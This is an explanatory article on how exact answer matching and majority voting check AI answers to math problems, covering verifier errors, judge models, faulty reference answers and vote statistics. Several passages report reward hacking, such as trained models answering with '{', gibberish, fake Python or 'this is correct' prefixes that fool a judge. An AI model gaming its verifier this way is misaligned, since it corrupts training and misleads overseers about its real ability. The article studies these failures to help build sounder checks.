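# Majority voting and exact answer matching as checks on AI answers, and why they do not extend to open-ended tasks

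## What exact answer matching and majority voting check

Exact answer matching and majority voting are two ways to check an AI language model's answers to problems with a definite result. Matching compares the model's final answer with a stored answer that people believe is correct. Voting needs no stored answer. The model attempts the same problem several times, and voting picks the most frequent final answer, even if fewer than half the attempts produced it. Both methods are common in mathematics, where the result is often a single number that a program can compare.

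*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem a child could solve. A kennel keeps three German Shepherds and two bulldogs. A German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a bulldog eats 3. How many kilograms of food do the dogs need for a week? The answer is 147. Here are five solutions a model might produce.

| Working | Final answer as written |
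|---|---|
| 3 × 5 = 15 and 2 × 3 = 6, so 21 a day; 21 × 7 = 147 | 147 |
| Shepherds 15 × 7 = 105, bulldogs 6 × 7 = 42; 105 + 42 = 147 | 147 kg |
| 5 × 7 = 35 and 3 × 7 = 21; 35 + 21 = 56 | 56 |
| 5 + 3 = 8 a day; 8 × 7 = 56 | 56 |
| 3 dogs for 7 days makes 21; 21 × 7 = 147 | 147 |

The top row and the first 56 follow solutions that OpenAI's models wrote, and the other three rows are invented. Both 56s come from forgetting that the kennel has more than one dog of each breed. The solution in the bottom row leaves out the bulldogs and the food, multiplies by seven twice, and reaches 147 by luck.

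A matching program compares each final answer with the stored correct answer, 147. After it removes the unit from "147 kg", three solutions pass and two fail. A voting program has no stored answer and returns the most common one, which is 147, with three votes to two for 56. If the solution in the bottom row had contained the same mistake as the two that gave 56, the final answers would have been 147, 147, 56, 56 and 56. Matching would still pass the two correct solutions, but voting would return 56 and could not detect the mistake, because it can only compare the five answers with each other.

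### Samples and final answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Generating a response this way is called sampling, and each complete response is a sample. Repeated samples differ because each token changes the probabilities of those after it. A solution that begins with "Each German Shepherd" may continue quite differently from one that begins with "The three German Shepherds".

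At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated answers should be identical, but in practice they often differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. The number of requests a server processes together affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers, which in turn affects the results. Majority voting needs more variation than this. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 samples per problem at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, the paper that gave majority voting its other name, self-consistency.

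They also drew the line between reasoning and final answer that both checks depend on. Each sample *i* consists of a reasoning path *rᵢ* and a final answer *aᵢ*. For arithmetic, their program took the first number after the words "The answer is" as *aᵢ*. The vote then returns the answer *a* with the largest count

Σᵢ 1(*aᵢ* = *a*),

where 1(·) equals one if the two answers are the same and zero otherwise. For the kennel the count is 3 for 147 and 2 for 56. The reasoning paths do not appear in the formula at all. They still matter a great deal to whether the model gets the answer right: when Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to write the final answer straight away, with no working, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

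### Right, wrong, accepted, rejected

The ground truth is that these dogs need 147 kilograms, whatever answer a model or answer key gives. The reference answer is the "147" in the data file. The two usually match, but someone has to check. For GSM8K, the set of 8,500 grade-school problems that includes the kennel, Cobbe and colleagues had different workers re-solve every problem, and repaired or discarded those where the answers disagreed. A second round on a smaller subset still found disagreements on 1.7% of problems. So the reference answers also depend on a kind of agreement, though among people who worked separately.

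A verifier is any procedure that takes a response and returns a verdict on whether it is right or how good it is. A matching program is a verifier, and a majority vote can serve as one if it accepts every response that shares the winning answer.

A verifier can reject a right answer, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. A crude matching program that compares characters and cannot handle units would produce a false negative by rejecting "147 kg". In the altered example, where 56 wins the vote, majority voting produces three false positives and two false negatives.

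Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts. On the original five solutions, the crude program accepts two answers, both right, so its precision is 100%. But three answers were right, so its recall is 67%. In the altered example, the vote's precision and recall are both zero. Real matching programs, like the crude one, tend to have higher precision than recall. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports precision above 99% and average recall of 86% on mathematics.

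Accepting the lucky 147 is not an error under these definitions, because its final answer is right. Someone who wants sound reasoning would call it a false positive, as Cobbe and colleagues do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, point out that the designer has to decide whether sound reasoning is required before counting errors. Here "right" refers to the final answer unless the text says otherwise.

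Coverage, also called pass@n, is the share of problems for which at least one of *n* sampled responses is correct, regardless of which one the system selects. The kennel problem counts as covered in both versions of the example, including the one where the vote returns 56. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) equates coverage with the performance of a system that has an oracle verifier, one that never errs. A system without an oracle does worse. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) put 150 questions to three models and found a correct answer among 16 responses in 87.7% of cases, while the vote picked a correct one in 78.4%.

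### Scoring, choosing and training

Developers use these checks for three different jobs, and an error that hardly matters in one can ruin another.

The oldest job is scoring a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics from the research group Epoch AI, works by matching. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* awards one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Both kinds of error count here, and they push the score in opposite directions. If a model truly solves a share *p* of the problems, and the verifier has recall *R* and accepts a fraction *f* of wrong answers, the expected score is

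*Rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If a grader has 86% recall and no false positives, a model that solves 60% of the problems scores about 52%. Uneven losses can change how models rank, whereas the ranking would survive if every model lost the same fraction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records such a fault from January 2026. A grader had mishandled one problem, and re-grading earlier runs showed that five model configurations had solved it. On a set of about 50 problems, that is a difference of two percentage points for each configuration.

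A model can also guess the right answer, but problem writers can make this less likely. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes problems whose answers are large numbers or complicated objects, so that a guess succeeds less than 1% of the time. A small whole number like 147 is much easier to guess. Choosing answers that are hard to guess does less to ensure that the problems themselves are correct. A second review of a random subsample in 2024 found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, yet the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the set.

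The checks can also choose which response to return. A user asks a question, the system samples many solutions, and it has to hand over one. Nobody has a reference answer at this point, or there would be no need to ask. False positives do the most harm here. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out the case of a verifier that accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability *f*, where the system returns a random pick from whatever the verifier accepted. If each sample is right with probability *p*, then more samples raise the chance of success only up to

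τ*p* / (τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

which is the verifier's precision on that problem. Take a hard problem that the model solves one time in ten, and a verifier that accepts every right answer and only one wrong answer in ten. The ceiling is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, however many samples the system draws. Now take a verifier that rejects half the right answers but never accepts a wrong one. Its ceiling is 100%, and the false negatives cost only extra sampling.

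Majority voting also has a ceiling, because drawing more samples does not help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Iyengar reports that voting accuracy stays near 43% while coverage climbs to 98% for an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, conclude that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer rather than producing one. That seems correct for problems of this type, because the model had already produced the right answer to most of the problems that the vote got wrong.

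Exact answer matching can also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, an automatic verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the kennel example, suppose the crude program that rejects "147 kg" assigns the rewards. The five solutions receive 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. The careful solution at the top and the lucky one at the bottom both get +1.22, so training reinforces them equally. The correct solution that ended in "kg" gets −0.82, the same as the two solutions that answered 56.

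The damage from the rejected "147 kg" may be slight, because the model can learn to leave off the unit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that was perfect except for one planted fault. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and took longer to become about as accurate as with a clean verifier. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", one model began writing imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary number. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier, according to Gupta and Joshi's figures.

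So the dangerous error in training is a false positive that the model can learn to trigger, even if the error rate is low at the start. False negatives can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with an ordinary rule-based verifier in which false negatives slowed early learning and final accuracy was 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when they were corrected.

### From trained verifiers to rule-based rewards

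In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues used answer matching to train a verifier. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer matched the reference, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On new problems, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier ranked highest, which helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. Results got worse beyond 400 samples per problem, and they suspected that the larger search was turning up wrong solutions that the verifier ranked highly.

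A year later, Wang and colleagues counted final answers instead of using the second model. Their method required no labels or extra training, but they noted that it applies only when the final answer comes from a fixed set.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used exact answer matching as the source of reward in large-scale training. The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and a fixed rule compared it with the reference answer. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, and majority voting among samples raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek did not use learned verifiers for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during long training by raising the score without doing the task better, which is called reward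 hacking. The company also acknowledged that it had no comparably dependable reward for tasks such as writing.

The stored answer to the kennel problem came from workers who solved it independently of any model, so a match is evidence from outside the model. A majority vote shows only that one model tends to repeat an answer, which is good evidence when its mistakes differ from each other and poor evidence when they coincide, as the 56s did. Neither check works for an essay or a research plan, because there is no stored answer to match and two good ones will rarely be alike enough to count as the same vote. Judging them requires some other procedure, and the main question about any such procedure is what supports its judgments when there is no stored correct answer.

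## Comparing an answer with a reference answer

Most matching programs run several tests in a row, from the fastest and strictest to the slowest, and accept an answer as soon as it passes one. Suppose the question is how likely two dice are to show a total divisible by three. Twelve of the 36 possible rolls do, so a model may answer 12/36, while the reference answer is 1/3. The two are obviously equal, but a program has to establish this step by step, and each step adds an error of its own.

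### From response to verdict

The developer first prescribes a format, in most prompts by telling the model to put its final answer in a box so that the grading program can find it. In LaTeX, the typesetting code that models use for mathematics, this means writing `\boxed{\frac{12}{36}}`. A model that solves the problem but ignores the format may score zero. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares the original and instruction-tuned versions of several models on 500 competition problems, counting a problem as solved if the grader accepted at least one of 20 responses. The tuned version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below the original with a grader that relies on text patterns, but 0.8 points below with Math-Verify, an open-source library from the company Hugging Face that parses the mathematics. Changing the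 grader therefore narrowed the gap by 50 problems. Hugging Face's own leaderboard had a similar fault, and the company's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports re-scoring all 3,751 models on it.

The program then extracts the answer. Models that reason at length may box an intermediate result, so the training setup in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reads only the box after the marker that ends the reasoning. Extracting too much text also causes errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested three common verifiers on correct answers with the words "The answer is" left in front, and they accepted only 28% to 49% of them.

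Normalising the string means removing differences that carry no meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs, a final period, or the choice between two LaTeX commands that print the same fraction. This is fast and catches many mismatches, but 12/36 and 1/3 remain different strings. Each rule also discards information, so a program that strips units will correctly accept "147 kg" for the kennel's 147 but will also wrongly accept "147 grams".

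The program can now turn both answers into decimals. Both fractions come to 0.333…, so 12/36 passes. Because computers round decimals, the program has to allow a small difference, and developers often set it as a proportion of the reference answer. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, an answer *a* matches a reference *r* if

|*a* − *r*| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |*r*|.

For a reference of 1/3, this accepts the rounded answer 0.33333, which seems reasonable. For a reference of 10,000, the right-hand side is 1, so 10,001 passes. At 1,000,000 it is 100, and the program accepts 200 wrong whole numbers. Xin tested a verifier with this tolerance on answers that were off by one. The verifier rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The overall false-positive rate was 16%, which only reflects how many of the reference answers were that large.

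A stricter tolerance raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. The default in HKUST NLP's grading package, *(Math) Evalution*, is 10⁻⁹, which puts the threshold at a billion. Whole numbers need no tolerance, so a program should compare them exactly, especially on benchmarks with large answers, such as FrontierMath.

Some answers, such as *x*² + 2*x* + 1, have no single decimal value, and a program should also accept equivalent forms such as (*x* + 1)². To compare them, developers use an algebra package such as SymPy, which can subtract one expression from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero. The same method can compare fractions such as 12/36 without rounding. But the program has to parse the answer first, and parsers are fragile enough that *AceReason-Nemotron* specifies the exact versions of its software and calls that combination of versions crucial.

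*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) describes a more lenient design. Its program generates many equivalent forms of the model's answer and the reference answer, and accepts the model's answer if any form appears in both sets. It also accepts any answer that Math-Verify accepts. Requiring only one of the two verifiers to accept an answer recovers correct answers that the other misses, but it also lets a wrong answer pass if either verifier makes a mistake.

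All of these steps can fail when an answer is written partly in words. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reference answer (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) and a response of "all real numbers except −4". The strings differ, neither answer is a number, and a formula parser cannot process the English. The remaining option is to give a judge model the problem, the response and the reference answer, and ask whether the two answers agree, which a capable judge can easily determine in this case.

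Judges also make mistakes, sometimes on much simpler cases. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* that a specialised judge called Omni-Judge had rejected an answer that differed from the reference only in how far a fraction was simplified. Such a judge could therefore reject 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3.

### Equivalent forms that verifiers reject

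In principle, 12/36 should pass at the numerical comparison. Xin tested working software by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period or leaving a fraction unreduced. If the software rejects one of these rewrites, that is certainly a false negative, so nobody has to grade by hand. Other changes made the answer wrong on purpose. In all, Xin applied 43 kinds of change to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts.

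The audit covered four verifiers. Two were configurations of the Math-Verify library, one for LaTeX and one for plain expressions. The others were a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project and a cascade that compares answers as strings, then as numbers, then as algebraic expressions.

| Verifier | Returned a verdict | Accepted equivalent forms | Unreduced fractions | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
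| Math-Verify, plain | 100% | 53.8% | rejected all | rejected 97.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 100% | 79.9% | accepted all | rejected 37.5% |
| String normaliser | 100% | 95.2% | rejected all | rejected all |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | no verdict | no verdict |

The cascade is roughly the procedure described above without the judge model. It could not parse any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions, but every verdict it returned on an equivalent form was correct.

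The string normaliser has the highest acceptance rate even though it rejected every unreduced fraction. Xin's rate leaves those fractions out for the normaliser because it counts only the forms that a verifier is meant to handle. If the rate counted all 31,266 equivalent forms for every verifier, Xin's figures imply that it would be about 87% for the normaliser and about 42% for the plain setting of Math-Verify. The two settings of Math-Verify gave different results on half of all forms, so the library's name alone does not identify the grader.

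Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the LaTeX setting and 74% in the plain one. Both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it with a period added. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings rather than difficult mathematics. That conclusion partly reflects the test's design, since about half of the rewritten forms changed whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected sets at about the same rate, 37.5% compared with 37.2% for whitespace and punctuation changes.

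Still, the repair takes so little work that every developer should make it. If trimming the string fixed all of those failures, the LaTeX setting would accept about 98.6% instead of 79.9%. The test needs no labels and runs on ordinary processors, so a developer can apply it to any verifier before relying on it.

### Rules and judge models on real responses

Testing a checker on rewritten reference answers shows which forms of a correct answer it rejects, but not how often models write those forms. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong and gave them to two judge models. The judges agreed that 38.5% of these responses were correct.

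That figure is a share of the rejections, and the share of right answers that were rejected is much smaller. The data set had more than 250,000 problems with four responses each, so if the checker accepted nearly all the rest, it rejected about one right answer in ten. The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

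To measure recall directly, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four training sets, sampled two responses per problem, and had GPT-4o label whether each response matched the reference. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. They then ran three rule-based verifiers on the responses from one strong open model and found precision above 99% and average recall of 86%.

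Recall, the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts, fell to 78% on a harder set of problems and was only 47% for Hugging Face's verifier on a set of general science questions. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, because they solve more of the problems with complicated answers. A rule-based verifier can therefore understate the progress of the best models in particular.

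These false negatives harm training most on hard problems. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the checker marked every response wrong on half of the problems, while judge models did so on only 35%. When every attempt at a problem scores zero, each score equals the group average, so training has nothing to reinforce.

Huang and colleagues tried to recover the correct answers that rules reject by using a hybrid verifier, in which rules check every response and a small judge model checks only those the rules reject. On a fixed set of responses, this raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using each verifier to provide the reward. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks peaked at 57.3% with the hybrid and 55.0% with rules alone. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer.

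Training the judge to check answers improved its precision and recall on fixed responses, but the trained judge failed as a source of reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply. GPT-4o's assessment of the responses later fell steeply, and accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the judge accepted. Adding rules in a hybrid didn't prevent this, because the rules always reject such text and the hybrid sends the responses they reject to the judge.

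Huang and colleagues then tried 13 such tricks on a range of judges, using 471 problems. Near-empty answers fooled their trained judge 29.5% of the time. Prefixes such as an assurance that the answer is correct fooled it 35% of the time, up from 21.7% before its extra training. Larger judges were harder to fool on average, but they could still be fooled.

xVerify, a fine-tuned judge, did much better. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. The larger version that Huang and colleagues tested accepted about 1% or less of the answers that used each main type of trick, and a training run with xVerify showed no reward hacking. They suggest that written reasoning gives the text under review a way to influence the judge.

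The untrained small judge in the successful hybrid was also easy to fool in this test, yet the researchers saw no hacking when they trained a model with it. They suspect that the model was too weak to find the tricks. If so, the absence of hacking with one model is poor evidence that a stronger model won't fool the same judge.

### Equations, sets and short olympiad answers

Answers are harder to check by rule when they are mathematical objects. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Checks based on SymPy rejected −4*in* when the reference answer was −4*ni*, although the two are equal. They also rejected a correct generating function that used the letter *m* instead of the reference's *n* and omitted the reference's introductory words.

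To compare rule-based checking with a model judge, the researchers sampled 200 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. Math-Verify accepted the answer in half of them, and o3 accepted it in the other half. Two people then judged each case. In the 168 cases where they gave the same verdict, o3 was right 94% of the time and Math-Verify 6%. The 6% is not Math-Verify's accuracy on such problems, because the sample included only disagreements, where exactly one of the two is right.

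The detailed results are more worrying for rule-based checking than the headline result. Math-Verify's reported precision and recall imply that it accepted 93 of these 168 answers and that 88 of those 93 were wrong. Huang and colleagues' precision of 99% came from data sets with mostly short answers, so it may not hold for matrices and piecewise functions.

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with three verifiers: Math-Verify, a small fine-tuned judge called general-verifier, and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger general-purpose model. The table gives average accuracy over several benchmarks after training; before training, it was 13.3%.

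| Verifier used as reward | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for numerical answers. When the answers were mathematical objects, training on general-verifier's rewards left the model worse than before training, even though general-verifier had agreed with people in 83% of the disputed cases. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that even a slightly imperfect verifier can spoil training. Reward hacking seems at least as likely an explanation, because Huang and colleagues fooled general-verifier with gibberish 18% of the time and with misleading prefixes 22% of the time.

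Model grading of short answers can be very accurate when no model is being trained against the grader. Luong and colleagues built IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers, and prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract each final answer and compare it with the reference. On 800 solutions also graded by humans, the grader accepted 517 of the 525 right answers and one of the 275 wrong ones, a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 98.5%. Some of the solutions came from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself and the rest from o3, so the grader was partly marking its own work, but comparing answers with a reference left little room for bias.

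### When the reference answer is wrong

These comparisons all assume that the reference answer is correct. If it is wrong, even a perfect comparison rejects the right answer and accepts the mistake. Ballon and colleagues found incorrect reference answers while checking Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. After cleaning the problem statements, they graded five models on the 4,181 problems suited to answer matching, once with Omni-Judge and once with GPT-5 mini. A different model came first under each judge.

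Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 answers by GPT-5 on which the judges disagreed. The mistake was nearly always Omni-Judge's, but in 11 of the 100 cases the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a more general answer, which was correct. GPT-5 mini rejected it because its instructions were to treat the reference as correct, while the weaker Omni-Judge accepted it.

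Errors are concentrated among the disagreements, so the rate of 11 in 100 does not apply to the whole benchmark. If it holds for all 338 disagreements, about 37 problems have a faulty reference, or 0.9% of the 4,181. The true rate is probably higher, since nobody examined the problems on which the judges agreed. GSM8K's 1.7% disagreement rate is of the same order, while Epoch AI's 42% figure for FrontierMath covers errors of any kind, not only wrong answers.

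An error rate of 1% or 2% in the reference answers matters little when models score 60%, but a great deal when scores approach 100%, because a model that solves every problem can score no higher than the share of references that are correct. Faulty questions have the same effect. Ballon and colleagues found 61 Omni-MATH problems that depended on an image, and most of these problems were missing theirs. GPT-5 responded to one of the 61 by asking for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked it wrong for not answering 23.

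Reference answers can also come from a model. Aggarwal and colleagues used the majority answer of GPT-OSS-120B for each of their 248,748 training problems. The same model was also the most successful of their three verifiers. In the run that used it as the verifier, a reward therefore showed that an answer agreed with GPT-OSS-120B, and that model's mistakes could go unnoticed. The test problems came from other sources, so the improvement in accuracy does not depend on these reference answers.

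### Choosing a verifier and reporting the result

Rules are usually enough for whole numbers and simple fractions. Their mistakes are mostly false negatives, and they run quickly. *AceReason-Nemotron* reports checking 1,024 answers in 3.9 seconds with 64 parallel processes. A strong general-purpose judge is better for testing a model on answers that are sets, intervals or formulas. Hacking is a smaller danger in testing because the model is not learning from the judge's verdicts.

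Training is harder to get right, and the published advice on it seems to conflict. Huang and colleagues recommend rules wherever their recall is high and a hybrid elsewhere, preferably with a judge that gives a verdict without written reasoning, such as the fine-tuned xVerify. Aggarwal and colleagues prefer a general-purpose model to a fine-tuned one, but they did not train with xVerify, and the fine-tuned judge that failed in their experiment writes out its reasoning. Both sets of results count against small fine-tuned judges that write out their reasoning. A separate grader should regularly score a sample of responses, whichever judge supplies the reward, because that is how Huang and colleagues detected the collapse.

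Anyone who publishes a score should say how the grading worked. Xin recommends reporting the verifier, its version, its extraction settings, the software it ran on and the share of responses on which it returned a verdict. Munjal and colleagues recommend giving results from more than one grader.

It would also help if developers read a random sample of the rejected responses and reported how many were right. If a verifier accepts a share *s* of all responses, almost none of them wrongly, and a share *q* of its rejections are in fact right, the true accuracy is about

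*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*.

If one in ten rejections is mistaken, a reported score of 60% corresponds to a true accuracy of 64%. At the 38.5% rate that Xu and colleagues found, the true accuracy would be 75%.

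## Voting when there is no reference answer

Majority voting needs the same tools for extracting and comparing answers as matching does, but their mistakes now affect which answer wins.

### Carrying out a vote

The program samples the model *n* times at a temperature above zero and extracts a final answer from each response. It then groups the answers it treats as equivalent, even if they are written differently, and returns the answer from the largest group. In the count Σᵢ 1(*aᵢ* = *a*), the equals sign refers to this equivalence.

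If a program doesn't merge equivalent answers, a wrong answer can win the vote. Suppose ten responses to the dice question give 1/3 three times, 12/36 twice, 0.33333 once and the wrong answer 11/36 four times. A program that compares strings returns 11/36, by four votes to three, although six of the ten responses are right. Merging answers that fall within a tolerance of each other can make the groups depend on the order of comparison. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, for example, 1,000,000 matches 1,000,090, which matches 1,000,180, but 1,000,000 does not match 1,000,180. Converting exact answers to a standard form, such as a reduced fraction, before counting avoids this dependence on order.

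*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy of Minerva, Google's mathematics model, with and without algebraic comparison of answers. On the MATH benchmark, algebraic comparison raised the voted score of a mid-sized version from 42.2% to 43.4%. It raised the score for single answers almost as much, from 26.5% to 27.6%, although there are no votes to merge when the model gives only one answer. Most of the gain therefore probably came from fairer grading rather than better vote counting.

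*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* leaves responses with no usable answer out of the count. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) breaks ties at random. With this rule and only two possible answers, adding a second sample doesn't make the vote more accurate, because if the two samples disagree, the answer is picked at random. An odd number of samples is therefore better for yes-or-no questions.

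Finally, the program can abstain if the winner's share of the votes falls below a chosen level. The developer has to decide whether to calculate that share from all the responses or only from the usable answers. If 16 responses yield five usable answers and four of them agree, the winner's share is 25% of the responses but 80% of the usable answers.

### Why the most common answer is often right

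The simplest case has two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a vote of three is right when all three samples are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If each of three independent votes has a probability *p* = 0.6 of being right, the majority is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. Five votes give 68.3% and 41 give about 90%. By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. At *p* = 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly lists steadily rising accuracy as a general property of voting.

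Separate samples from one model meet the independence condition once the question and prompt are fixed. But *p* differs between questions, so the formula cannot be applied to its average. If a model answers the same 60% of questions correctly on every sample and the rest incorrectly on every sample, its average accuracy is 60%, and voting does not change that.

Different models can also fail on the same questions. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies made trading calls, and a majority of three independent voters with their accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The observed figure was 59.9%. A common way to express the loss is the effective number of votes,

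*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. It was 0.96 here, which makes the three models worth 1.03 votes.

In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) estimates the correlation separately for each of 19 cases, finds it negative every time, and takes this as a sign that wrong answers scatter. The estimator cannot support that conclusion, because it compares the votes on one problem with the accuracy calculated from those same votes, which gives −1/(*N* − 1) whatever the votes were.

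When many answers are possible, the scatter of wrong answers matters because the right one no longer needs half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and ten different wrong answers 7% of the time each. Most samples are wrong, but the right answer is more than four times as common as any wrong one. It only has to be the modal answer, the one the model would give most often over an unlimited number of samples. Lewkowycz and colleagues give the intuition that there are many ways to answer a question incorrectly and very few to answer it correctly.

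Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures the scatter as the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. In the example above it is 10%. Althoubi tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3, which can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first. Reasoning made wrong answers rarer, but those that remained coincided more often. On AIME, a high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, wrong answers coincided 10% to 14% of the time without reasoning and 19% to 26% with it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions with four options each, they coincided 61% to 65% of the time without reasoning and 74% to 77% with it.

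### The original results

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested voting on four language models, UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and GPT-3, and averaged each result over ten runs. They compared the vote with a single answer in which the model always chose the most probable token. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, the largest model at 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It raised the accuracy of UL2, the smallest, from 4.1% to 7.3%.

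The gain from voting depended on what made the answers vary. When LaMDA gave its most probable answer to each of 40 prompts that differed only in the order of the worked examples, voting on those answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting among 40 random samples raised it to 27.7%.

Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples gave most of the benefit. Their method works only when final answers come from a fixed set, but they suggested that a good measure of whether two texts agree might extend it to open-ended writing.

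### How many samples a vote needs

More samples make it clearer which answer is modal, and Lewkowycz and colleagues give a rough criterion for how many are enough. Let the two leading answers have true probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. After *k* samples, the observed share of each answer typically strays from its true value by one standard deviation, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*), and stays within two of them about 95% of the time. The answers are clearly separated if the leader's share minus two standard deviations still exceeds the runner-up's share plus two:

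*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 2[√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))] / √*k*.

Solving for *k* gives

*k* > 4[√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With the top two answers at 40% and 30%, the square roots of p(1 − p) are 0.490 and 0.458. The square of their sum is 0.899. Multiplying this by 4 and dividing by 0.01, the square of the gap between the two shares, gives about 360 samples.

| Leading answer | Runner-up | Samples to separate them | Chance that the leader is ahead after 40 samples |
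|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 39 | over 99% |
| 60% | 40% | 96 | about 90% |
| 40% | 30% | 360 | about 78% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 700 | about 72% |

The last column compares the leader with only one rival, using a normal approximation and counting ties as half. It shows how strict the criterion is, since a vote over 40 samples usually finds the 40% answer, but nobody can be confident that it has. The bottom row is the best case for a right answer at 30% on a four-option question, where the three wrong options share the other 70%. At that same 30% accuracy, the vote needs about 700 samples, compared with 39 when errors scatter over ten answers.

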